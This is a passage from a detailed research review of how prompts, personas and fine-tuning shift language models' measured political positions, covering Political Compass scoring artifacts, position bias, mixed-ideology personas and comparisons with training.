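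In other kinds of tests, models took up left-wing positions more readily. In simulated debates run by Elbouanani and colleagues, models switched to the user's side more often when the user was left-wing than when the user was right-wing. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi had models write essays and found that most models with a left-liberal default would also express more extreme left-liberal views. They interpret this as a bias toward those positions and away from others. Their conclusion is about the positions models can reach, so it can hold even for a model that moves further when steered right.

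### What would show real resistance?

To show that models are easier to move to one side, a study has to report three numbers for each model: its default position, its signed movement along the axis that the cue addresses, and its final distance from the target on that axis. Movement alone favours the direction in which the model has more room to move, while distance alone favours the pole that the model started near. A model that ignored its instructions could still score well on distance. The share of the available room that the model covered combines the two measures, but it becomes unreliable when the model starts almost at the pole.

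A model would show evidence of real resistance if it repeatedly stopped short on one side despite having plenty of room to move, across several wordings and with cues of comparable strength. Independent judges could rate the strength of the cues before researchers test any model. Researchers would also have to count refusals by direction, because a model that refuses only right-wing personas is resisting them even if its other answers move a long way.

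Comparing models with different defaults would test more directly whether the starting position explains the asymmetry. If it does, a model that starts right of centre should move further left than right. In the audit, Grok 4.3 starts slightly right of centre on economics, and anyone can use the released answers to check whether its movements fit that prediction. But one model so close to the midpoint would be weak evidence either way. A better experiment would be to fine-tune two copies of the same model to start equally far left and right of centre, then give both the same personas.

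## How much of a measured range comes from the questionnaire?

A model can appear to move because a researcher reordered the answer options or translated the questions, or appear immovable because it doesn't understand the questions. Debevc and colleagues examined how much such problems distort positions on the Political Compass in a September 2026 study of eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families.

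### Three hundred versions of the same test

The models have between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each one the Compass with no persona, with a persona for each quadrant, and with a centrist persona. They also ran each model at three levels of numerical precision, because people often store weights at lower precision to save memory, which might change the model's answers.

For each combination of model, precision and persona, the researchers sampled 300 of the 134,400 possible versions of the prompt. The versions varied in language (14 in total), introductory text, instructions, answer labels, the order of the options, and the length and wording of the persona. The researchers used *Latin hypercube sampling*, which spreads a small sample so that each choice comes up about equally often; each language, for example, appears about 21 times. This gives good estimates of each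 factor's average effect, but not of every interaction between factors.

In the main test, the researchers scored each model from the probabilities it assigned to the four options instead of from a written answer. They averaged the options' points, weighted by those probabilities. A model that is 60% likely to agree and 40% likely to disagree therefore gets a score between the two, whereas the IBM benchmark would record it as agreeing.

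### How the Compass turns answers into points

The publishers of the Compass do not disclose its scoring formula, so the researchers reconstructed it by submitting 372 complete sets of random answers to the test's website for scoring. The score is a weighted sum of the answers, so they fitted a linear model to 322 of the sets to recover the weights. The model predicted the scores of the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points.

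The study found that 18 of the 62 statements affect the economic score and 43 affect the social score. One statement, about whether a free market requires limits on monopolies, affects neither. An earlier reconstruction in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* counted 17 economic and 45 social statements. It counted the monopoly statement as social, along with one other statement that the newer study counts as economic.

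| | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that count | 18 | 43 |
| Average effect of going from one end of the answer scale to the other | 1.11 points | 0.47 points |
| Standard deviation of the score under random answers | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

Both axes are 20 points long, so each of the 18 economic statements counts for more than a social one. Three complete reversals on economic statements move a model about 3.3 points, while three on social statements move it about 1.4. A persona that happens to address a few economic statements directly can therefore appear to have an unusually large effect. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* lists 14 questions under the test's economy topic, so at least four of the 18 statements scored on the economic axis come from other topics.

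The spread of random scores also matters for coverage, the share of map cells reached in the 200,000-persona study by Bernardelle and colleagues. A program that filled in the Compass at random 200,000 times would reach roughly a third of the cells, given the standard deviations in the table and the grid size implied by the published percentages. Three of the seven models in that study covered less.

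Those models' positions clustered in the libertarian-left quadrant, and more tightly than random answers would, so the models were not answering at random. But a coverage figure of a third does not by itself show that a model can adopt many political outlooks.

### Why meaningless answers end up in the middle

Language models often favour an option because of its position in the list or the letter beside it. Without a correction, this bias can look like a political view. A model that always picked the first option would score 0 on the economic axis but would be 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis.

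The two axes differ because of how the test words its statements. Agreement counts toward the right on half of the 18 economic statements and toward the left on the other half, so giving the same answer to all of them cancels out. The 43 social statements split 31 to 12, so 19 of them are not offset. Each of those 19 can move the score about 0.235 points from the centre, for a total of about 4.5, close to the 4.36 from the full formula.

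To remove this bias, Debevc and colleagues used four arrangements of the answers, reversing the order of the options, the order of their labels, both, or neither. A model that always picks the first option then chooses "strongly disagree" in half the prompts and "strongly agree" in the other half, so its average score is zero, the same as for random guessing.

This correction makes a nonzero average position more trustworthy, but it also shrinks the measured range of a model that only partly follows the questions. For example, a model might respond to the content of half the statements and pick the first option for the rest. A persona that would move a fully responsive model to +8 would move this one only to about +4. If a model's answers don't depend on the content at all, it scores at the centre under every persona, which could be mistaken for balanced views or resistance to steering.

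The correction does not remove every habit unrelated to content. A model that always chose "strongly agree", wherever that option appeared, would still score well away from the centre on the social axis.

### Checking the individual answers

To find out what lies behind a position near the centre, the researchers took the model's most probable answer to each statement and calculated two measures for each axis:

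- *Extremeness* is the share of answers that are "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree".
- *Directional agreement* is the share of answers that move the model toward the position its persona calls for. With no persona, the researchers counted answers that move it toward the libertarian left, where earlier studies had placed most models.

Two of the four options are strong, and two lie on each side of the axis, so random guessing gives 0.50 on both measures. On the social axis, a model that always agreed could reach 0.72 in directional agreement because the statements split 31 to 12. The researchers therefore calculated the share separately for each group of statements and averaged the two results, which lowers that model's score to 0.50.

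The table shows results for the economic axis.

| Model | Extremeness, no persona | Directional agreement, no persona | Directional agreement, libertarian-left persona | Directional agreement, libertarian-right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
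| Qwen 3 4B | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Gemma 3 1B has a directional agreement of about 0.50 on both axes under every persona. Its answers contain no political direction that this measure can detect, so its position near the centre is not evidence of centrism or of resistance to the personas.

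Yet Gemma 3 1B chooses a strong answer about four times in five. The chance level for extremeness is 0.50 only if a model guesses evenly among the options. Debevc and colleagues also give 0.50 for a model that always picks the same position, but the first and last options are strong answers in all four arrangements, so a model that always picked the first would have an extremeness of 1. A preference for the ends of the list could therefore explain Gemma 3 1B's high extremeness, even if the model has no strong views.

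Gemma 3 4B has a similar but milder problem. Under the libertarian-right persona, 70% of its economic answers are strong, but only 53% point to the right. The strength of answers is a useful measure only if they match the persona's direction clearly more often than chance.

Without a persona, directional agreement rises with model size in both families. The larger models also separate the personas more clearly, so part of their wider range may come from their ability to answer the questions consistently. This could also partly explain why large models had higher coverage in the 200,000-persona study, although the small models in that study were larger than Gemma 3 1B.

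### Is the movement larger than the measurement error?

For a capable model, steering can have a much larger effect than any change in test procedure. With no persona, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis. A laissez-faire persona moved it to +6.94, and a Marxist persona moved it to −7.42. These two scores are 14.36 points apart, or 72% of the axis. The model moved about 76% of the way from its no-persona score to the right end of the axis, and 65% of the way to the left end. The seven commercial models in the May 2026 audit moved roughly 80% of the way in both directions, but the questionnaires and personas differ.

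Language was one of the largest sources of unwanted variation. Scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.8 points across the 14 languages, about a twentieth of Gemma 3 12B's 14.36-point economic range. This comparison understates the effect of language, because the range is the distance between two extremes. If the languages follow a bell curve, the two most different would be about 1.7 to 2.7 points apart. That is still much less than the gap between the personas, and changing the language usually did not change the personas' left-to-right order.

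Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could shift the scores about as much as French or German, so the effect does not simply depend on how much training data a language has. The researchers suggest that the models apply broadly the same political ideas in every language, while translation and word choice shift the result slightly. Such shifts can still hide a weak steering effect. In the 2024 persona study, for example, two small models unexpectedly moved toward the authoritarian pole, but by no more than a typical language shift.

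In the larger models, lower numerical precision had the smallest effect. Temperature mattered more, because a high setting spreads probability across the options and pulls every persona's average toward the middle. Raising it from 0 to 2 reduced the spread between personas in all four of the largest models. The effect was stronger in Qwen than in Gemma, so the temperature a study uses can change which model family has the wider measured range.

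### Does rewording the prompt create false movement?

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, tested ten ways of wording the instructions on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Wording strongly affected the models' economic scores and affected their social scores less consistently. On 8 Values, a second questionnaire, wording had a statistically significant effect on every axis for every model. Temperature and similar settings made almost no difference. This does not contradict the temperature results for Gemma and Qwen, because Kamal and colleagues used no personas and so did not measure the spread between them.

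Rewording had little effect in the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, but most of their models were probably much larger. Small models seem more sensitive to wording, as Mistral-7B was in the persona study. Kamal and colleagues mainly report significance tests, which show that wording affects the scores but not how many points it could move them.

Rewording can have little effect on a model because its answers have little to do with the questions, so the lack of an effect doesn't necessarily mean the model is stable. Wording had no significant effect on the economic score of the smallest model Kamal and colleagues tried, a compressed Llama with 1 billion parameters. In the newer study, persona wording did not significantly affect Gemma 3 1B on either axis.

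The amount of detail in a persona also affects the range. Debevc and colleagues described each persona either with a short label or with several sentences about its economic and social principles. In the larger models, the longer descriptions usually pushed positions further from the default, especially toward the ends of the economic axis. They made no difference in models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. An experiment that uses only short labels will therefore tend to understate the range of large models and can make large and small models look more alike than they are. The study can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of training.

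### What changes when a model reasons first?

In a separate English-only test, each model wrote an answer to a statement before choosing one of the four options. The Qwen models did this both with and without a built-in mode that generates a chain of reasoning first. Comparing results with and without this mode for four Qwen models under six conditions gives 24 pairs.

Reasoning reduced the scatter between differently worded prompts. For each model and condition, the researchers drew an ellipse around the positions from all the prompt versions. The ellipse was smaller with reasoning in all 24 pairs, typically by about half. On a map that plots every prompt version, the points would therefore cover less area with reasoning, even if the average positions of opposed personas were just as far apart.

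With reasoning on, the Qwen models' economic scores also moved left by an average of 0.33 points. Their social scores moved an average of 0.20 points toward libertarian, but this shift varied too much between models to establish a general direction. The reasoning and non-reasoning modes used different temperatures and length limits, so reasoning may not have caused all of these changes.

The gap between reasoning and answering directly was wider. Scores with reasoning were 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than scores from the main test, though only 12 prompt versions per model matched exactly. A shift that was equal across conditions would not change a model's range, because the default and steered positions would move together. But if a study measured the default directly and the steered positions after reasoning, it could record almost two points of movement that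 did not come from the persona.

### Do multiple-choice answers exaggerate movement?

A multiple-choice question can record a slight change in a model's view as a full change of side. Suppose a model's essay on a policy gives good arguments for and against it and comes out slightly against. With a persona, the essay might change by only a sentence or two and come out slightly in favor, but the multiple-choice answer would change from "disagree" to "agree". The Compass makes this more likely because it has no neutral option.

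Researchers have known since 2024 that a questionnaire's format affects models' answers. According to a summary by Kamal and colleagues, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* found that answers flipped when the test forced models to choose an option, and changed again when questions were slightly reworded or models could answer openly. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that their forced-choice format may exaggerate steerability by removing ambivalence and hedging, and leave a free-text version to future work. Bernardelle and colleagues used fixed choices because written answers to millions of prompts would have taken too much computing.

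Macmillan-Scott and colleagues made the most direct recent comparison, testing loaded wording and political premises in both formats. In the free-text version, ten models wrote answers of up to 50 words. Three of the ten then rated every answer on a five-point scale without being told which model had written it, and each answer's score was the median of the three ratings. In a sample of 200 answers, 95% of these scores were within one point of the human consensus. The table gives the average difference between opposed prompts across the ten models, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

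| Cue | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded wording | 0.92 points | 0.55 points |
| Political premise | 0.73 points | 1.55 points |

Loaded wording had a larger effect in multiple choice than in free text for nine of the ten models, although the researchers had predicted larger effects in free text. Among the seven models with public weights, changing the terms reversed the model's side in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of free-text pairs. The free-text figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model rated the answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

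The multiple-choice version of the premise test measured whether a model agreed with the premise, while the free-text questions assumed it, so the results do not show that free text generally allows more movement. The wording comparison is fairer because both formats covered the same policy, although one used a statement and the other a question.

The format also changed individual results. For the seven models with public weights, the model fell on the same side in both formats in 70.6% of matched cases. The correlation between the two formats' scores was 0.58, which is too low to treat one format as a substitute for the other.

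These prompts contained political cues but did not assign the model a persona. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), a thesis, analyses the chosen options and written explanations in 156,000 responses to the Compass from six models under various personas. The explanations had more in common than the chosen options did, so some of the apparent movement probably came from similar arguments leading to different choices. But shared phrases do not prove that two texts support the same policy, since opponents can both appeal to fairness.

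Some of the nuance in a written answer disappears when the model has to choose an option. In the English-only test by Debevc and colleagues, 28.6% of the explanations contained a word or phrase from a list of common qualifiers. This is only a rough indication of how often a model with a mixed view had to pick one option, because the list cannot distinguish real doubt from ordinary cautious phrasing. When the explanation and the chosen option both gave a clear answer, they agreed 95.0% of the time, but only 75.3% of the time for Gemma 3 1B.

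Multiple choice can still be the better method for other purposes. *QSTN* (2025) compared eight ways of getting ten models to predict people's answers to an American election survey. The methods gave significantly different results, and restricting the models to the available options worked best. But the people surveyed had also chosen from fixed options, so the result does not establish which format is better for measuring how far a model's expressed views can move.

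Gemini 2.0 Flash also showed a wide range in Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's study, which used essays instead of forced choices. But the model that rated those essays may have scored passionately written ones as more extreme than their positions were. To measure how much of the range depends on the format, a study could give the same models the same personas in both formats and have people rate the written answers.

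## Which positions and combinations are hardest to reach?

A model that can reach both ends of two axes separately may still have difficulty combining positions on them. Many people combine views from different political camps, such as socialism and traditional views on religion and family. In recent tests, language models came closer to the familiar pairings of left with progressive and right with traditional than to these mixed positions. The political centre was also hard to reach. When instructed to be centrist, some models gave milder answers that were not balanced between left and right.

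### Asking for two axes at once

In the main audit by Bućan and colleagues, each persona took a side on either economics or social order. The models' positions still fell mostly along a line from the progressive left to the traditional right, and few landed in the other two quadrants. The design might have caused this, because no persona specified a mixed position.

Bućan and colleagues therefore ran two pilots with personas that each take a side on two axes. The first combines economics with government power, and its personas include the left-wing, authoritarian Vanguard Collectivist and the right-wing, libertarian Sovereign Individualist. The second combines economics with society, and its personas include a left-wing traditionalist and a free-market progressive. The same seven models answered the same 70 statements under each persona, five times instead of ten.

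To calculate coverage, the researchers plot a model's average position under each of the four personas on a square that measures 100 points on each side. They join the four points and divide the area inside by the area of the square:

coverage = area of the quadrilateral / 10,000

Low coverage can mean that a model moves only a short way or that its positions on the two axes move together. Suppose a model stops 20 points short of the pole on each axis under every persona. Its four points form a square with 60-point sides, so its coverage is 36%. A second model reaches (90, 90) and (10, 10) when asked for the familiar pairings, but only (60, 40) and (40, 60) when asked for the mixed ones. It spans 80 points on each axis, compared with the first model's 60, but its coverage is only 16%.

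In the table, the matched corners pair left with liberty or progress, and right with authority or tradition. The mixed corners reverse those pairings. The last two columns show how much further, on average, a model ended up from the mixed corners than from the matched ones.

| Model | Coverage, economics and government | Coverage, economics and society | Extra distance to mixed corners, government | Extra distance to mixed corners, society |
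|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 38.7% | 32.5% | 3.9 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 33.9% | 32.9% | −0.7 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 33.6% | 23.2% | 2.7 | 12.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.3% | 11.3% | 10.7 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 | 14.5% | 10.6% | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 12.8% | 12.7% | 4.2 | 5.8 |

The mixed corners were harder to reach in 13 of the 14 comparisons. Grok was the exception, and only on the government map.

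All seven models moved toward the mixed corners. If a model's position didn't change with the persona, its average distance from any two opposite corners would be at least 70.7 points, wherever it started. The measured averages for the mixed corners were 32 to 53 points.

Grok's starting position does not explain its gap. Its default in the main audit was 45.8 on economics and 59.1 on society, which is about 71 points on average from either pair of corners. Under the personas, it still ended 11.2 points further from the mixed pair than from the other pair.

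The evidence is limited because each persona has only one wording, so a weakly written left-wing traditionalist persona could produce some of the gap. The published distances also average the two mixed corners together, so they do not show which was harder to reach.

Every model covered less of the society map than of the government map, and Bućan and colleagues conclude that the society axis is harder to push. The distances suggest that this is true mainly when the position on society has to go against the position on economics. Averaged over the seven models, the distance to the matched corners was about 35 points on both maps, but the distance to the mixed corners was 41 points on the government map and 45 on the society map.

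In the first pilot, each model's society score varied by 32 to 62 points across the four personas, even though no persona mentioned that axis. The models combined authority with tradition only under the right-wing authoritarian persona, which moved all of them into the traditional half of the axis. Under the left-wing authoritarian persona, every model stayed on the progressive side, above 60.

### Is the model that moves most also the one with the widest range?

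Bućan and colleagues divide the models into a wide-range group (Qwen, Grok, GPT-5 and Kimi) and a narrow-range group (Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini). The groups had the same members in both pilots and were at least 10 percentage points apart in each. They were less clearly separated on dispersion, the average displacement over the main audit's twelve personas. But both pilots use the economic axis and the same models, so the second is only partly an independent check.

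Dispersion and coverage differ most for Grok. Its dispersion of 28.8 is slightly below Claude's 29.2, yet it covers more than twice as much of the government map and almost three times as much of the society map. Dispersion averages mild and hardline personas and counts movement in any direction, including directions other than the prompted one. Coverage is based on four strong personas and is high only when a model keeps their positions well apart. Based on coverage, an operator who wants an unusual combination of views has good reason to try Grok before Claude.

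In the first pilot, every model's economic score varied by at least 50 points across the four personas. Bućan and colleagues therefore understate how far the narrow-range models moved when they write that these models answered close to where they were without a persona. The area these models covered is small partly because they changed their other answers less, or changed them along with their economic answers.

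### The authoritarian left

Debevc and colleagues report results for the two mixed quadrants of the Political Compass separately. They gave Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models a persona for each of the four quadrants and measured directional agreement, the share of answers on the persona's side of the axis. Random answers would score 0.50. The table averages the results over seven models and leaves out the smallest Gemma, whose answers were at chance level throughout.

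| Persona | Economic answers | Social answers |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Libertarian right | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Authoritarian left | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Authoritarian right | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Of the four personas, the authoritarian-left one produced the most consistent economic answers but the least consistent social ones. Only Gemma 3 27B gave authoritarian answers to more than half of the social statements (0.53). The same model scored 0.81 on the social axis with the authoritarian-right persona, so it can give authoritarian answers when the persona's economics are right-wing.

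The authoritarian-left persona seems to have moved the models in the authoritarian direction, removing most of their libertarian lean but not reversing it. With no persona, about 37% of the seven models' social answers were authoritarian. The persona raised this to 48%, and the share rose in every model. Debevc and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a failure to move most of the models in the authoritarian direction.

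On average, telling a model to be a right-wing libertarian made it no more libertarian on social questions. The persona's social score was 0.63, but the models' social answers were already 63% libertarian by default. The left-wing libertarian persona raised that share to 79%. Both mixed personas were hard to reach on the social axis but not particularly hard on the economic one, which is consistent with the pilots.

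The models almost never refused explicitly. In a separate English-only test, they explained their answers before choosing an option. Refusal phrases appeared in 0.04% of the authoritarian-left explanations on social statements, and in 0.05% of those where the model answered in the wrong direction. A phrase search can miss polite evasions, but the models nearly always gave an answer.

The explanations suggest what went wrong in at least some cases. Playing an authoritarian leftist, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. It also disagreed with "an eye for an eye", arguing for reforming offenders and addressing the conditions that lead to crime. The Compass scores both answers as libertarian, but a committed communist might well give the first. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often this happened.

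### The political centre

On the Compass, even a centrist has to take a side on every statement. They can end up near the middle either by balancing left and right answers or by choosing "agree" and "disagree" over "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree".

The centrist persona mainly reduced how strongly the models answered and hardly changed the direction of their answers. In Gemma 3 27B, the share of strong answers fell from 0.61 to 0.21 on economics and from 0.57 to 0.26 on social questions. The left-wing share of economic answers fell only from 0.71 to 0.64, and the libertarian share of social answers went from 0.70 to 0.71. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 32B showed the same pattern, though the drop in strong answers was smaller for Qwen.

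A model that supports mostly the same policies as before, but states its support less firmly, would appear to have moved toward the centre on an ideological map. A position near the centre can therefore exaggerate how much the policies a model supports have changed.

It is less clear that the model failed. Debevc and colleagues point out that the centre of the Compass need not match any public's average opinion, and that a mainstream view in one country may be off-centre in another. A real centrist might also give mostly libertarian answers to a questionnaire that asks about racial superiority and retribution. Researchers would need answers from self-described centrists to judge the persona.

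In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) report that six commercial models had limited ability to reproduce German party positions, particularly those of centrist parties. They had the models play party leaders and respond to 418 policy statements from eleven elections. The statements come from Wahl-o-Mat, an official German quiz that compares voters' answers with those of the parties. Because the parties answered the statements themselves, researchers can check a persona's answers against a real position.

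This result depends both on whether a model will adopt a party's positions and on whether it has learned what they are. Bućan and colleagues note that reproducing a party's platform is difficult in itself, especially for centrist parties. If a model has learned only that a party is moderate, it has little basis for predicting the party's response to the Wahl-o-Mat statement that shops in Bavaria should be open after 8 p.m. on weekdays. The responses of a party with a strong ideology may be easier to predict.

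An earlier version of the study, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024), gives detailed scores for ChatGPT-3.5, now a very old model. Identical answers count as 1, opposite answers as 0, and a neutral answer paired with a definite one as 0.5. A model that always answered "neutral" would therefore score at least 50% with every party.

| Leader played | Agreement with own party, no persona | Agreement with own party, with persona | Best match for the persona's answers |
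|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 58.8% | 65.4% | Greens, 67.1% |
| Greens | 63.5% | 70.0% | Greens, 70.0% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 61.6% | 66.7% | Greens, 68.2% |
| FDP (liberal) | 53.3% | 61.0% | FDP, 61.0% |
| CDU-CSU (conservative) | 54.7% | 67.8% | CDU-CSU, 67.8% |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3% | 55.9% | CDU-CSU, 63.8% |

Every persona brought the model closer to its target party, but three of the six still matched another party better. The AfD persona moved the model by almost 13 points, one of the two largest shifts, but was still the furthest from its target. It was closer to both the CDU-CSU and the FDP than to the AfD. In this version, the researchers recorded refusals as neutral, so the score may hide some reluctance to speak for the AfD.

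The FDP combines free-market economics with fairly liberal social views, which makes it the closest of these parties to a mixed corner. The FDP persona's answers agreed with the FDP 61.0% of the time, barely more than with the SPD (60.3%), the Greens (59.0%) or the CDU-CSU (58.3%).

The study also compared telling the model "you are" the politician with telling it "I am" the politician. The results differed by at most 4.4 points for any leader and party, so for this model it mattered little whether the description applied to the model or to the user.

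### An earlier test of unlikely combinations

Researchers had already found a similar problem in written text, without using political axes. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) studied *incongruous personas*, in which one trait makes another less likely, according to surveys of real people. The paper's example is a political liberal who supports higher military spending.

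Researchers took 60 stances on politics, race and gender from surveys by the American Pew Research Center. For each stance, they created two personas who held it, one from a group whose members usually do and one from a group whose members usually do not. Seven models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama 2, wrote statements as each persona. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned stance, and its judgments closely matched human ones in a sample of 1,200.

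On average, the models were 9.7 percentage points less likely to express the assigned stance when the persona was incongruous, meaning that the stance was unusual for the persona's group. The gap was largest in politics, where the success rate was 92.5% for congruous personas and 75.9% for incongruous ones. The rate was 91.6% when the prompt gave only the stance and no group, so adding a group that fitted the stance made almost no difference, while adding an unusual one lowered it by about 16 points. Although the prompt stated the stance outright, the models sometimes argued for the opposite one because it fitted the group.

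People with such combinations of views are common. Liu and colleagues calculate that 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. The models' exact scores are dated, because all seven models are from 2023 and GPT-3.5 already reached 100% on congruous political personas. But GPT-3.5 reached only 83.5% on incongruous ones, and the later pilots suggest that better models still have the problem.

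### Training data, post-training or the questionnaire?

Models may have trouble with mixed positions because few people write from them. If most left-wing text in the training data is also socially progressive, a model told to be left-wing will tend to express progressive views too. Liu and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that models overgeneralise from a group to its typical opinions. This fits their results well, since the models reverted to the stereotype even in free text. The authoritarian left is harder to explain this way, because communist governments and their supporters have written a great deal.

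Developers also change models after the initial training, which could make some positions harder to express. A general aversion to authoritarian answers cannot explain the Gemma and Qwen results, because the same models gave many more authoritarian answers as right-wing authoritarians. The 2024 study also provides some evidence against later training as the main cause. It compared versions of Llama 2 trained only on example answers with versions further trained to produce the answers that raters prefer. The further training narrowed the gap between congruous and incongruous political personas from 10.7 to 9.1 points in the large model and from 26.2 to 24.0 in the small one. But both versions had already had some post-training, so the comparison does not rule out an effect of the earlier stage.

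The questionnaires are a third possible cause. In the 8values-style questionnaire, some statements count toward several axes, so an answer that moves a model's score left can also make it more progressive. No statement on the Compass affects both axes, so the problem there would be that the social statements describe a mostly conservative kind of authority, concerned with punishment, tradition and hierarchy, and leave out the kind that a revolutionary party would exercise.

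The pilots provide some support for this explanation of the authoritarian-left result. When the questionnaire had a separate axis for state power, all four wide-range models scored in the authoritarian-left quadrant, and their society scores stayed progressive under the same persona. The Compass has a single social axis, so authoritarian answers about state power and progressive answers about society would partly cancel out. However, the pilots also used different models and longer personas, so the questionnaire is not the only difference.

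The questionnaire cannot fully explain the extra distance to the mixed corners. Every model answered the same questions, yet on the government map that extra distance ranged from −0.7 points for Grok to 11.4 for Kimi. The 2024 study also found its gap without scoring any answers on axes. Most likely, models do tend to bundle views together, and the questionnaires exaggerate this in some places, especially on the authoritarian left.

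Part of this can be checked without running a model, because Bućan and colleagues have published the weight of every statement. Those weights show which answers would bring a score closest to each corner. If even those answers leave the score far from the mixed corners, coverage should be measured as a share of the area the questionnaire allows instead of the whole square.

Separating the three explanations would take a two-stage experiment. Researchers would first write new statements that each count toward one axis, with examples of authority from both the left and the right. They would then give the old and new questionnaires to the same models under the same personas, in several wordings, and to people who hold the mixed views. If the gap disappeared with the new statements, the old questionnaire would be the cause.

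If a gap remained, researchers would repeat the test on an open model saved at each stage of its training. A gap already present after the initial training would point to the data used there, while one that appeared or widened later would point to post-training. The model is hardest to test right after its initial training, because it does not yet follow instructions reliably. Researchers would have to write the opening of a text by, say, a religious socialist and measure which views the model adds as it continues.

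## How much further do fine-tuning and activation steering reach than prompts?

Fine-tuning and activation steering may move a model to positions that no prompt reaches, but the evidence is mixed. In the closest comparison, fine-tuning separated political positions about three times as widely as short prompts did on the Political Compass, but the prompts produced the wider range when the same models voted on bills in Congress. Activation steering moved one small model from almost always giving liberal answers to an even split, and hardly moved another. None of these experiments used prompts as forceful as the hardline personas of Bućan and colleagues, so it remains untested whether training can overcome the limits of strong prompting.

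### What fine-tuning adds to the map

Political fine-tuning data usually consist of questions paired with answers from one political camp. Training on them makes those answers, and similar ones, more probable. The model may pick up the camp's opinions, its vocabulary, or just a tendency to take sides. Researchers measure the shift by giving the original and fine-tuned models the same questionnaire.

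Each fine-tuned version of a model adds one point to the map, as a persona does, but producing it requires a training run. Fine-tuning studies therefore compare a handful of versions, while a persona study can test 200,000 descriptions.

The best-known early demonstrations date from 2024. David Rozado made left-wing, right-wing and "depolarizing" versions of one model. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, summarize *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* by Chen, He and colleagues, who trained models on openly political material and found that the ideological shift spread to topics outside the training data. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda fine-tuned models for *PoliTune* and had another language model judge the output's ideology. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, warn that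 such judges often lack validation.

*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites earlier work as evidence that models can be "steered to occupy any region of the political spectrum". The few trained versions in that work are not enough to show that models can reach every region.

### Prompts and training on the same models

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, directly compared prompts and fine-tuning. They divided American politics into five positions, from Progressive-Left to Conservative-Right, and fine-tuned a separate version of three small models (Phi-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters) for each position.

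Most of the training examples came from the recorded views of American politicians, which GPT-4o rewrote as first-person opinions to produce about 22,000 question-and-answer pairs. The researchers assigned politicians to the five positions based on which bills members of Congress had co-sponsored. Members who co-sponsor the same bills get similar scores on a scale from 0 (most progressive) to 1 (most conservative). Other training tasks included ranking five statements by agreement and filling gaps in party manifestos.

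The researchers tested each model untrained with the position named in the prompt, trained on the position without naming it in the prompt, and trained with it named. On the Political Compass, the gap between the Progressive-Left and Center versions was 2.4 points with the prompt alone and 7.4 points with training alone. On Political Coordinates, a 30-question quiz, the gap between the two outermost positions grew from 4.2 points to 28.5. On two ten-question quizzes, scores differed between positions only after training. Naming the position in the prompt added little when the model was already trained on it.

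Training was less successful at separating neighbouring ideologies. On the Compass, the Progressive-Left and Left-Wing versions ended about 1 point apart, and the two right-wing versions ended 1.9 points apart. Neither gap was statistically significant.

The prompts in this comparison were weak. They named an ideology without explaining it, and the researchers describe their starting models as pre-trained models without task-specific fine-tuning, which often follow instructions poorly. The training also covered answering political questions in the format that the tests used. Even the condition without a named position included a system prompt instructing the model to hold a strong and unwavering ideology, so it did not isolate the effect of training.

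A more capable model can move further than this with prompts alone. In the study by Debevc and colleagues, personas spread Gemma 3 12B's positions over almost three quarters of the Compass's economic axis. Fine-tuning may therefore have moved the three small models further than prompts did because they handled the prompts badly.

The voting test supports that reading. Each model decided whether to co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills, and the researchers scored its choices the same way as those of real members. The table shows the scores of the Progressive-Left and Conservative-Right versions.

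| Model | Prompt only | Training only | Training and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.15 to 0.87 | 0.24 to 0.88 | 0.21 to 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.12 to 0.88 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.16 to 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.11 to 0.87 | 0.26 to 0.79 | 0.26 to 0.79 |

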